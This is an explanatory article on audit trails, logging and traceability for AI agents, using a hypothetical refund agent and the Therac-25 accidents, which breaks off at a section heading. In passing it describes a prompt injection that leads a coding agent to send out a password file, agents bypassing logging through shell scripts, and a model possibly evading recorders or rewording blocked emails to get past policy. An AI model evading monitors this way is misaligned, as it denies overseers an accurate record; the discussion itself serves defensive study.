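# Audit Trails and Traceability as Safety Mechanisms for Autonomous AI Systems

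## What an audit trail is and what an autonomous system records

An audit trail is a chronological record of a system's actions, kept and protected so that another person can check it. Accountants and computer security staff have relied on such records for decades. Audit trails matter for autonomous AI systems because these systems send messages, change files and move money, often with nobody watching each step.

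*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. A company's AI system reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email on behalf of an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed confidential information. The company now needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that in most deployed systems, nobody can answer these questions with confidence. It uses *accountability* for the ability to answer them, and *auditability* for the property that makes this possible, which is that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence. It is less clear whether such evidence makes a system safer, since it might prevent similar incidents or only make them quicker to investigate.

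### Agents, tool calls and state

An agent is a program that acts on other systems, usually with a large language model (LLM) choosing its steps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a tool.

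The loop starts when an event arrives, such as a message from a user. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, its stored memory, the descriptions of its tools and the message. The model returns an output. If that output contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on steps.

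Some of what the agent uses remains after the loop ends. State is everything stored that affects what a system does next: code, configuration, memory, files and open tasks. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent that people run on their own machines, keeps sessions and transcripts on disk. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how information from earlier exchanges shapes its later behavior.

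### Logs, histories and trails

A log is any automatic record of events. An execution history is a log of one run that records its inputs, decisions, tool calls, results and changes in order. It becomes an audit trail when someone keeps and protects it so that a person other than the operator can check it. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back to the inputs, components and people that produced it.

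The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly distinguishes audit logs from audit trails. Its *audit log* entry covers any chronological record of system activities. Its *audit trail* entry adds a purpose, and one of its definitions requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation. Neither entry mentions protecting the record or having an outsider read it. Both matter for agents because the company that runs the agent is often the party whose conduct is in question.

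Most records that software teams keep serve purposes other than auditing. Developers write debugging logs to find faults and leave out whatever does not help with that. Live monitoring raises alarms as problems occur. Performance dashboards show totals and averages, from which nobody can reconstruct an individual decision. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) contrasts the usual measurements of processor, memory, disk and network with what it calls decision lineage: the agent's observations, the action it proposed, the policy decision, the tool that ran and the result.

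The difference shows up in default settings. As of April 2026, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the widely used open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, lists eight fields for a tool call. They include the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. The arguments and the result are also included, but only as opt-in fields, and the standard advises software makers not to capture model inputs and outputs by default because this content is bulky, often private and expensive to store. A team that keeps the defaults may therefore know that a payment tool ran but not how much it paid. None of the eight fields identifies the person or rule that authorized the call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's identifier, name and version, which help show who acted.

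### A refund of 450 dollars

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that answers customers and may issue refunds, but any refund above 200 dollars needs a supervisor's approval. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent reads the order, asks for permission, refunds 450 dollars and writes a note to its memory. A reasonably careful recorder would make five entries.

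| Entry | Time | Event | Input or arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Request arrives | Customer 5512: machine from order 7731 arrived broken | Run 88 starts |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | Agent reads the order | Order 7731 | Paid 450 dollars, delivered three days ago |
| 3 | 10:02:19 | Agent asks for permission | Refund of 450 dollars, order 7731, reason: damage | Supervisor approves at 10:09:40, approval A-12 |
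| 4 | 10:09:42 | Agent pays the refund | 450 dollars to the customer's card, order 7731 | Payment service accepts, reference P-603 |
| 5 | 10:09:45 | Agent writes to memory | "Customer 5512: damage refunds approved" | Note saved |

Each entry also needs fields that the table leaves out for lack of room. Here is the payment, entry 4, in full.

| Field | Content | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
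| Time | 10:09:42, two seconds after the approval | When did it happen, and after what? |
| Identity | Refund agent, run 88, acting for the shop | Which program acted, and for whom? |
| Authority | Approval A-12, the supervisor's name, the 200-dollar rule | Who or what allowed it? |
| Input | The customer's message, the order data, the approval | What information had reached the agent? |
| Arguments | 450 dollars, card on file, order 7731 | What exactly did the agent request? |
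| Result | Accepted, reference P-603 | How did the other system respond? |
| Software version | Versions of the agent, model, instructions and payment tool | Which software should an investigator examine? |

An investigator can answer fewer questions when a record is missing a field. Without the authority field, an approved refund and an unapproved one leave identical entries. Without the arguments, an investigator can count payments but can't tell whether one was for $450 or $4,500. Nian and colleagues have built measures of record quality around such gaps.

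"Accepted" in the result field means that the payment service took the request. It doesn't show that the refund was right, or even that the machine was broken. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) makes this point about HTTP 200, the standard web code for success. Conventional monitoring treats a service that returns this code as healthy, but the code is not evidence that an agent's work is correct.

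Entry 5 contains a mistake. The supervisor approved one refund. The note reads like standing permission.

### Where recording can take place

Engineers can place a recorder at several points between the model and the outside world, and each point has its own blind spots.

A recorder inside the agent can capture plans and stated reasons, which give more direct access to what the agent was apparently trying to do than anything recorded further out. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes recording reasoning steps, plans and reflections in a fixed format and linking them to the actions that follow. But the model's explanation is itself a model output and may not describe what actually produced the action. The record may also be lost or compromised if the agent crashes or an attacker takes it over.

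A second place to record an agent's actions is the software that runs it. *A^2E* (2026) attaches its recorder to points that agent frameworks already expose, such as the start of a model call or a tool call, so that no agent has to describe its own execution. Each entry records what the agent did, when, and which earlier operation led to it. This method can miss anything the agent starts outside the framework, and *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes that a single shell command is enough to get outside it. If the refund agent had made the payment by running a script it wrote, the framework would have recorded only "execute script, success", without the payment.

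One layer down, the operating system records every process, file and network connection, including those the script opens, but not their purpose. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. On shared machines, the records also include unrelated activity from other programs. *AgentSpy* (2026) avoids this by starting each task in a fresh, isolated environment and recording every action there at system level.

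A gateway is a checkpoint that tool calls must pass before they run. Nian and colleagues describe their own gateway, Aegis, which allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. For the refund, these fields cover most of the second table. Aegis records less about responsibility, because it captures the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain of agents and people behind the call. A gateway also doesn't record actions that bypass it.

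The last candidate is the target system, in this case the payment service, which keeps its own ledger. This ledger is probably the best evidence available of whether the service sent 450 dollars, because neither the agent nor the shop writes it. It records the account, amount and time, but nothing about the broken machine or the supervisor.

A full account usually needs more than one recorder, and the records must then be joined. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, a tool that combines the traffic between an agent and its model with operating system events. It matches them by tracing which process started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and searching for the same filenames or commands on both sides. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 raw events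 into 37, and a second language model that read the result flagged the attack. Zheng and colleagues write that these signals establish cause definitively. That seems too strong, because closeness in time is only a clue, and two busy agents can easily act within the same half second. An identifier that travels with the action, like approval A-12, links the records directly.

### Why agents are harder to reconstruct than ordinary software

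When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often reproduce the failure by running it again on the same input. This mostly does not work with agents. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents with four different models on 200 questions that require several lookups, for a total of 8,000 runs. Ten runs of the same agent on the same input produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. With one model, Llama, the runs had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks. Question answering is very different from handling refunds, so the exact rates may not carry over.

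Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally pick each word partly at random. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services still give varying answers at "temperature 0", the setting at which the model always picks its most probable next word. In the passage Willison quotes, the lab attributes this to server load, because the service processes requests in batches, the batch size changes with traffic, and the arithmetic changes slightly with the batch size. Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so slows the system, by about 34 percent on average in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

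Even a repeatable model would not make an agent repeatable, because the agent's environment changes. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in what a tool returns can change the steps an agent takes. Rerunning a live agent can also have real effects. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events as examples, and an investigator who replayed run 88 against the real payment service might pay the customer twice. The record made at the time is often the only good evidence of what happened.

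Delegation makes an agent's actions harder to trace. Nian and colleagues describe agent A handing a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains B's call, but not A's request or how B chose that skill. In OpenClaw and similar agents, a skill is a written description of how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can yield different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the skill's text what the agent did with it.

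An agent's memory can make a failure appear long after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes a stale memory record at step 3 that appears as a failure at step 18. The gap grows when memory carries over between sessions. Suppose customer 5512 returns in a month with another broken machine, and the agent reads its own note and pays without asking the supervisor. The record of that later run would show an unapproved payment and a note of unknown origin. Entry 5 of run 88 would explain them, but only if someone had kept it. Attackers can also exploit memory that persists. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists, among other risks, hostile content that distorts logs and stays in long-term storage, where later sessions can reuse it.

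### Current advice to developers and deployers

Researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced guidance on managing agents. One of its ten principles is auditability, which requires that authorized parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

Under the guidance, developers should build agents to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The record should also capture the agent's reasoning: how it broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Users should get an interface for inspecting what the agent did for them. Deployers, the organizations that put the agent to work, should adapt the recording to their setting, protect the logs, make later changes detectable and connect the records to alerts and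 incident response. One way to make changes detectable is a hash chain, which links entries by cryptographic fingerprints. When several agents cooperate, the operator of the layer that coordinates them must keep the trail coherent.

For the shop, this means the developer supplies the fields and the shop decides, for example, that every refund must carry its approval number. The list goes well beyond the monitoring defaults described above. It is advice, and its drafters call their findings exploratory because the field is young. Legal duties to keep records are separate and apply to narrower classes of system.

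If the shop followed all of it, would the five entries make a wrong payment less likely, or only easier to explain? Have such records prevented harm in real accidents, or mainly settled arguments afterwards? How much detail is enough, and how would an outsider notice that someone had altered entry 4 or deleted a sixth? The recorder takes time and storage, and at some point it will fail. If it fails at 10:09:41, with the approval given and the customer waiting, should the agent pay? If the shop restores last week's saved copy, will the agent pay again? What should the agent do with a note in its memory that nobody can trace? And how much of this does the law leave to the shop?

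## Whether a record counts as a safety control

The shop's five log entries are a control by the usual definitions in computer security, but not by those of safety engineering, at least until something acts on them. Much of the disagreement about audit trails comes from this difference in vocabulary.

### Two meanings of "control"

The entry for *security control and privacy control* in NIST's online glossary lists definitions from several of the agency's publications. One is "measure that is modifying risk", which a note extends to any process, policy, device or practice that modifies risk. Another is "purposeful action on or within a process to meet specified objectives". A staff training course can be a control under the first definition, and a thermostat is one under the second.

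Security catalogues use the broad sense. NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, includes a family of controls on audit logging. One of them, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, covers failures of the logging itself. It requires the organization to alert designated people within a time the organization has set, and then to take any additional steps it has chosen, which may be none. An organization can therefore have a control in place that guarantees only that someone is told logging has failed. AU-5 is in the baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

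Security staff also sort controls by purpose. A preventive control blocks a harmful event, a detective control reveals one, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. ComplianceForge's *What is a security control?*, a vendor's guide, lists firewalls and encryption as preventive controls, and logs, audits and intrusion detection as detective ones. Under this scheme a log counts as a control whether or not it has ever helped anyone. Security controls also differ from safety controls in what they protect. One of the definitions that NIST collects describes a security control as a safeguard for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and doesn't mention injury to people.

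Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with active protective systems, such as emergency shutdowns. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its central term is *safety function*. The definitions part of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines this as a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. Schneider Electric quotes nearly the same words from a later standard for motor drives. Process engineers also use the word "control" for this idea. *Demonstrating Separation and Independence of Automated Systems* (2015) uses "safety controls, alarms, and interlocks" for automation designed to reach or keep a safe state when a hazardous event occurs.

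A basic guide from IEC (2004) describes a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover by 5 millimeters or more, a circuit cuts the power to the motor and applies the brake, and the blade must stop within one second. The safety function consists of that trigger, that action and that time limit. If the manufacturer fitted a recorder instead, it would store the time of each lifting to the millisecond but would not stop the blade from injuring the worker.

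Functional safety does cover some systems that provide information. The guide counts everything from the sensor to the final actuator as part of the safety system, including critical actions by a human operator. Under the 1997 definitions, a person who takes a safety action based on a device's reading can also be part of the system. IEC (2022) lists safety-critical information systems and widely distributed monitoring systems among the standard's applications, and the British safety regulator HSE lists informing operators about the plant's state as a function of plant control systems.

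Detection can have its own reliability target. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reproduces a specification for gas detectors. The function starts when gas reaches the detector and ends when the system has turned the measurement into an alarm or a shutdown command. A separate specification covers opening valves and starting pumps. But the engineers have decided in advance which gas concentration triggers the alarm and what the signal will set off, whereas few logs have triggers and responses defined in this way.

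IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, which excludes a wrong refund. The basic guide does allow engineers to apply the standard to systems that protect equipment or products, but the harm agents cause is mostly to data, money and privacy. To cover these harms, a safety control can be defined more widely as a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm, including harm that isn't physical.

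### The skeptic's argument

With that definition, the case against audit trails is short:

1. A safety control lowers the probability or the severity of harm.
2. A record by itself lowers neither.
3. So a record is not a safety control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a security specialist who thinks of controls as measures that modify risk has little reason to reject premise 1. The remaining question is whether premise 2 is true, and that depends mostly on the words "by itself". A smoke detector doesn't put out fires by itself either, and if dependence on other parts disqualified a record, it would also disqualify every sensor in an emergency shutdown system.

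The skeptic can answer that a sensor is part of a loop whose designer has specified the response, while most logs aren't part of any loop. This seems right, and it makes premise 2 a claim about practice. A record lowers the probability or severity of harm only if a person or system uses it, and in many deployments that doesn't happen in time.

The skeptic's view closely matches the ratings in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), which presents twelve design patterns for agents and marks which goals each one helps or hurts. The sandbox, which restricts the files, commands and network addresses an agent can reach, gets strong positive marks for security and safety and a negative mark for capability. The audit trail, which Yu classifies under observability, gets strong positive marks for trust and compliance, a negative mark for performance, and no mark for safety. These marks are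 a designer's judgments, not measurements.

Chemical engineers treat records as evidence about a plant's protections, not as protections themselves. They analyze a plant as a series of independent protection layers, such as a relief valve or an automatic shutdown, each of which can stop an accident without the others. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) lists seven core attributes of such a layer, including independence, reliability and auditability. A relief valve might work perfectly, but if nobody can check its tests, engineers should not count on it when they calculate the plant's risk.

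### Four ways a record might reduce harm

The most direct way for a record to reduce harm is to trigger an alert that interrupts it. Suppose a program watches the shop's log and suspends the agent when one customer receives a fifth refund within an hour. The first four refunds have already been paid, but the agent can't issue a sixth. In a comparable example from Lundteigen's text, firefighters put out a fire in 90 percent of cases if the detection system works and in 50 percent if it fails. A detector that fails one time in a hundred therefore reduces the chance that the firefighters fail from 50 percent to a little over 10 percent. Lundteigen made up these figures for teaching, but they show how a detector can change the outcome without fighting the fire itself.

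A monitor can detect a single forbidden action without keeping a record, but it needs some record of earlier actions to detect a pattern. For example, it cannot recognize a fifth refund unless it has kept the previous four in some form.

Process engineers accept an alarm as a protection layer only if it meets certain conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL) in the Safety Life Cycle* asks that the alarm and the operator's response be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. The credit they receive depends on the operator's training and time to respond, and on how reliably the alarm reaches the operator. Nuisance alarms and floods of alarms weaken the layer. Independence is probably the hardest of these conditions for an agent to meet. If the agent writes the log that the monitor reads, a single fault can produce a wrong payment and also hide it.

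A record can also be part of a corrective control, because it can guide repair. If the shop finds that the misleading memory note from run 88 led to unapproved refunds, it can use the log to find which payments relied on the note, recover the money, and delete the note. How much the control can correct depends on what the target system allows someone to undo.

The record may also lack the entry needed for the repair. In *Pollard*, Syed and Silaghi (2026) describe a runtime that checks and records an agent's steps. They acknowledge that if an outside service completes an action but the database fails before the runtime saves the result, the runtime cannot safely tell whether to repeat the action. For a refund, a wrong guess means paying the customer twice or not at all.

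Deterrence works before anything has gone wrong. The supervisor whose name appears next to approval A-12 has a reason to look at the order before approving it. An engineer who knows that the log will record who raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 may reconsider. Deterrence requires someone who expects a consequence, wants to avoid it and can act differently. The people who build, configure and supervise agents meet these conditions, and so do the companies that employ them.

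It is doubtful that the model meets the conditions for deterrence. A developer can write in the agent's instructions that every action is logged, and this sentence may change the model's output, as any other instruction may. But the sentence would have the same effect if no log existed. If nobody reads the logs, an employee eventually finds out, but a model that starts each run afresh cannot learn from earlier runs whether the threat is real. Developers can use logs to retrain a model to misbehave less, but then people are learning from the record and changing the system, which is a different mechanism from deterrence.

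A model that did adjust its behavior to being recorded might avoid the recorder instead of the harmful act. For example, it could carry out the act through a shell script that the framework logs only as "execute script, success." Neither Nian and colleagues nor Syed and Silaghi test for deterrence in people or models. Until someone shows that recording deters a particular model, a safety case should count deterrence only for people.

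There is better evidence for learning across incidents, at least in older industries. IEC's 2022 overview summarizes an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44 percent of cases, changes after commissioning in 20 percent, design and implementation in 15 percent, operation and maintenance in 15 percent, and installation and commissioning in 6 percent. About 65 percent of the failures were therefore present before the systems entered service, which an engineer could not have learned by examining a single failure. The overview presents this finding alongside the standard's safety lifecycle, which sets requirements for every phase from concept to modification.

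Functional safety also requires learning from operation. Lundteigen lists collecting and classifying failure data among the activities that keep a safety function reliable, because operators use the data to identify weak components and then replace them or test them more often. The failure database is not called a safety function, but if operators stopped keeping it, they would lose their grounds for trusting the safety functions they have.

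Learning from an incident doesn't help the people it has already harmed, and it can be slow. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Learning also requires an investigator to find the cause and an organization to make the change. But premise 2 is about the probability of harm, and a record that leads to a corrected specification lowers the probability of the next accident. A skeptic can defend the premise here only by considering each incident in isolation.

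### How much depends on time

For alerts, what matters most is the race between detection and harm. In process safety, as the consultancy Primatech explains, a protection layer must stop the chain of events within the time required. A simple model, which is illustrative and not based on measurements, shows what this means for a log:

share of harm averted = P(recorded) × P(noticed before the harm is complete) × P(response works)

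Suppose the recorder captures 98 percent of harmful actions, the response works 90 percent of the time, and the delay before someone notices is exponentially distributed with an average of 10 minutes. The chance of noticing in the next minute is then the same however long the harm has gone on, and the probability of noticing within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/10).

If an agent deletes a database in 30 seconds, the probability of noticing in time is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9 percent. Multiplying this by 0.98 and 0.9 gives about 4 percent. For a data leak that lasts six hours, the probability of noticing in time is almost 1, so the same multiplication gives about 88 percent.

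The formula assumes that all the harm occurs at the end, so an interruption at any earlier moment prevents all of it. This fits a transfer that becomes final after a waiting period, but in a leak, records escape throughout. If the harm builds up evenly, the middle factor becomes 1 − (10/*t*)(1 − e^(−*t*/10)), and the share prevented is smaller.

| Duration of the harmful event | Noticed before the end | Averted if the harm comes at the end | Averted if the harm builds up evenly |
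|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.9% | 4% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 56% | 32% |
| 6 hours | almost 100% | 88% | 86% |

Recording every action instead of 98 percent of them would raise the share of such deletions averted only from 4.3 to 4.4 percent. To avert half of them, the shop would have to cut the average delay from 10 minutes to about 36 seconds. In practice, that requires an automatic monitor that can suspend the agent without waiting for a person.

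The model's results can also be compared with IEC 61508, a safety engineering standard that grades safety functions by how much they reduce risk. According to IEC's overview, the lowest of its four levels covers reductions by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100. In the six-hour leak, 12 percent of the harm remains, a reduction by a factor of about 8.5. So a log with a decent response could avert most of the damage and still fall short of the lowest level. If the response works nine times out of ten, the factor cannot exceed 10, however good the recorder and the monitor are.

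Real systems could do better or worse than this. The model multiplies the three probabilities as if they were independent, but an attacker who suppresses a log entry also prevents anyone from noticing it. Assuming exponential delays may be too optimistic for an organization with no overnight staff, since an incident that begins at midnight will probably wait until morning. The model estimates only a record's value as an alarm and leaves out its value for repair after the event, deterrence and learning.

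### When the action has to wait for the record

Syed and Silaghi make the strongest skeptical argument, which is that a trace written after a call can explain it but "cannot prevent a known violation". Their runtime, Pollard, therefore checks each model or tool call an agent requests before running it, a step they call admission before execution. Pollard checks that the tool is registered, the arguments have the right form, the policy allows the call, any required confirmation is present, and the estimated cost fits the remaining budget. If a check fails, Pollard records a refusal and does not run the call.

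The budget check shows how closely a gate and a record can be connected. Pollard admits a call only if

settled spending + open reservations + estimated cost of the new call ≤ limit

and it makes the comparison and the new reservation in a single database transaction. Suppose that the shop allows its agents 2,000 dollars of refunds a day and has already paid 1,800. Two agents each want to refund 150 dollars at the same moment. If each looks only at settled spending, each calculates 1,950 dollars and pays, and the total reaches 2,100. With reservations, the first request brings the committed amount to 1,950 dollars. Pollard then refuses the other one because it would bring the amount to 2,100.

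Syed and Silaghi tested this with groups of processes that competed for a shared budget. In 122 groups, every worker that finished had kept its reservation to the end, and none of these groups exceeded the limit. They also tested three weaker counters: one that added up costs afterwards, one that locked only within a single process, and one that ignored open reservations. Each exceeded the limit by a total of 280 units. The total also exceeded the limit in two cases where a suspended worker's reservation expired, another worker used the freed capacity, and the suspended worker then finished its call. The tests ran on a single machine, so they did not cover the network failures of larger systems.

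Does the record or the gate prevent the harm here? It depends on what the gate looks at.

A gate that checks only that a log entry exists before an action runs would let through a wrong refund that was well documented. It would stop actions only when the recorder is down, and most of those actions would have been harmless. It still has some value against an attacker who disables logging to hide an attack, because disabling the log would also disable the agent.

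A gate can instead examine the proposed call and, for example, reject any unapproved refund above 200 dollars. This prevents harm without needing a lasting record. Nian and colleagues describe two such systems, AgentSpec and AGrail, which check actions at runtime and keep the agent's recent steps in memory but store no durable audit trail.

The budget gate can't work without a record of what the agents have spent and reserved, because it compares that total with the limit. If a safety system includes every part that its function requires, as IEC's guide defines it, then this record is part of the system, just as the sensor under the blade's cover is. The gate needs only a running total, though, while an auditor would also want to know who received the money and why.

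In these designs the gate prevents the harm, and the record is part of the preventive control only where the gate has to read it. Syed and Silaghi note that their checks cover the form of a call and its declared properties, that the runtime does not judge whether arbitrary content is safe, and that it cannot govern a call that bypasses it. For example, a 450-dollar refund with a valid approval passes even if the coffee machine is not faulty.

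### What blocking leaves unexplained

Nian and colleagues start from those limits. Suppose the company's agent in their example drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords it and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the database query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy. A gate that checks one call at a time cannot distinguish these cases either. The useful evidence is the blocked attempt, which is preserved only in the record.

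Nian and colleagues answer four objections to making auditability a requirement. One is that blocking harmful actions matters more than auditing them later. They agree that blocking matters a great deal, but say that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action still needs a trace, and a human override needs a record of who made it. They add that the same software can block and record in one step.

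This reply concedes the skeptic's main point. According to the paper, blocking reduces risk in real time, while auditing provides accountability for the system's behavior afterwards. That is a good reason to keep records, but it isn't evidence that they prevent harm, and the paper mostly avoids saying that they do.

The paper's own test results support a stronger reply. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, their gateway, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). In real use the attacks aren't prepared, so the operator can't know in advance how many will get past the gateway. To estimate that number, the operator has to review the calls the gateway allowed, which requires a record of them. Without one, the rules will keep allowing the same harmful calls. The audit trail serves the same purpose for the gateway as a failure database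 does for a safety function in a chemical plant.

Another objection is that ordinary observability, the traces and dashboards that software teams already use, is enough. Nian and colleagues reply that a dashboard may omit approvals, the kind of data involved and the caller's identity, and may lack protection against changes. This reply is convincing for accountability, but a live dashboard may well be more useful for interrupting harm in progress than a complete record that an auditor opens a week later.

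Some people expect auditing to matter less as models become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what their users and developers intend. Nian and colleagues answer that many failures arise outside the model, from changing services, updated skills, human approvals and combinations of several agents. Even a perfectly aligned model can't be audited if the system around it keeps poor records. They are right about outside causes. In the refund example, if the customer lied about the coffee machine, improving the model's intentions would not have revealed the lie. But if better models cause fewer incidents, auditing may still matter less because each record has less harm to avert, even though the remaining incidents are just as hard to explain without records.

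The last objection is that audit trails cost too much and invade privacy. The paper proposes recording selectively, removing or encrypting sensitive details, and storing hashed summaries in place of full content. Nian and colleagues admit elsewhere that they have not shown which of these methods keep a record good enough for an audit. This matters for safety because storing customer data in the trail gives attackers something new to steal.

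The two papers differ less in their engineering than in their slogans. Both put a checkpoint before the tool call and record refusals as well as permitted actions. Syed and Silaghi would consider the checkpoint the greater loss, because known violations would go ahead without it. Nian and colleagues would be more concerned about losing the record, since nobody could then establish what had happened or who had allowed it.

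### Three hard cases

A log that nobody reads is not yet a safety control. In the model, it averts no harm, however good its entries are, because the probability of noticing a problem is zero. A security auditor working from a catalogue of controls might still mark logging as present, and the company might believe that it has reduced a risk. The log may deter staff for a while if they assume that somebody checks it, and it can become useful later if an incident gives someone a reason to open it.

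It is less clear whether an alert counts as a safety control when it arrives after an irreversible act, because the harm can continue after the act is over. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, nobody can unsend the email. But if the alert comes two minutes later and an administrator changes the password before the stranger uses it, the company has avoided most of the damage. Under IEC's definitions, a safety-related system can serve this purpose, reducing the consequences of a hazardous event instead of preventing it. If the agent has instead deleted the only copy of a patient's scan, the alert can't help that patient. If it stops the agent, though, it may save the next scan in the queue, and for that event it is a preventive measure.

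The third case is a log that comes out only in court. It may determine who pays, but that is different from reducing harm. The log can still help correct a financial loss, though slowly and expensively, as when an agent charges a customer twice and a judge orders repayment because of the log. Damages don't undo an injury, so for an injured person's case, the log lowers harm only if the prospect of another lawsuit changes how somebody builds or supervises the next agent.

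## What records did in real accidents and incidents

When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine overdosed patients, investigators had no log of what the operators had typed, and someone may have died because of this gap. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from regulators' files, company memos, letters and depositions. Much of what engineers now know about the typing error behind two of the deaths comes from an operator's testimony in a lawsuit.

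### The Therac-25

On March 21, 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for an electron beam. Practiced and fast, she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to accept the remaining settings. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she switched it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units, out of the 202 requested. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed.

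The prescription was for 180 rads. Simulations later suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. The second shock came as he was getting up from the table to find help after the first. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. A working video monitor might have spared him the second shock, regardless of what the machine recorded.

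Two engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

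This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they reproduced Malfunction 54, and with practice Hager could produce it at will. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam, and if the operator changed the mode during that time, one part of the program acted on the change while another kept the old setting. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault either until Hager told him how fast to type. Two days after the accident, AECL had measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

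Experts failed to find the fault in a day of testing in March, but confirming it took about two days once somebody supplied the sequence and pace of the keystrokes. A log with the time of each keystroke could have supplied both on March 22, and the second Tyler patient might have lived. This is a guess, but I think most engineers would find it reasonable.

The engineers would still have had to consider an overdose possible when they read the log. If the log had kept only the final prescription, without the edits or their timing, the treatment would have looked ordinary.

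A log would also have recorded the wrong dose. The machine displayed 6 units, probably because the radiation burst had saturated the chambers that measured it. Leveson and Turner write that nobody can determine each victim's exact dose, because clinics that simulated the faults measured widely different totals.

At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, a patient treated in December 1985 developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that hold the blocks used to shape the beam, but they had discarded the trays before anyone recognized the reaction as abnormal. AECL answered their letter with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. But AECL had modified the hospital's machine in September 1985 because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, so its files already contained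 information that would have helped the staff. The hospital put the injury down to "cause unknown" and reached the right diagnosis about a year later, after the machine had overdosed another of its patients.

Leveson and Turner include audit trails among the basic practices that AECL neglected, and say designers should design software from the beginning with ways to get information about errors. They also want engineers to record the reasons for design decisions, so that nobody accidentally undoes a precaution in a later version. As a model for informing users, they describe a US Air Force requirement that contractors document every safety-related failure, including failures of similar systems, together with the corrective action, and keep this history current throughout the system's life. A log of individual treatments would contain neither this history nor the reasons for design decisions.

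"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" cautions against learning too narrowly from any one accident. AECL fixed individual software flaws as they came to light, but a different flaw caused the overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The older Therac-20 contained the fault behind the Tyler deaths, but it had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault only blew fuses, sometimes three times a week when new students were learning the controls. The hardware had protected patients from the fault for years before Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual editing.

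### Recorders in vehicles and aircraft

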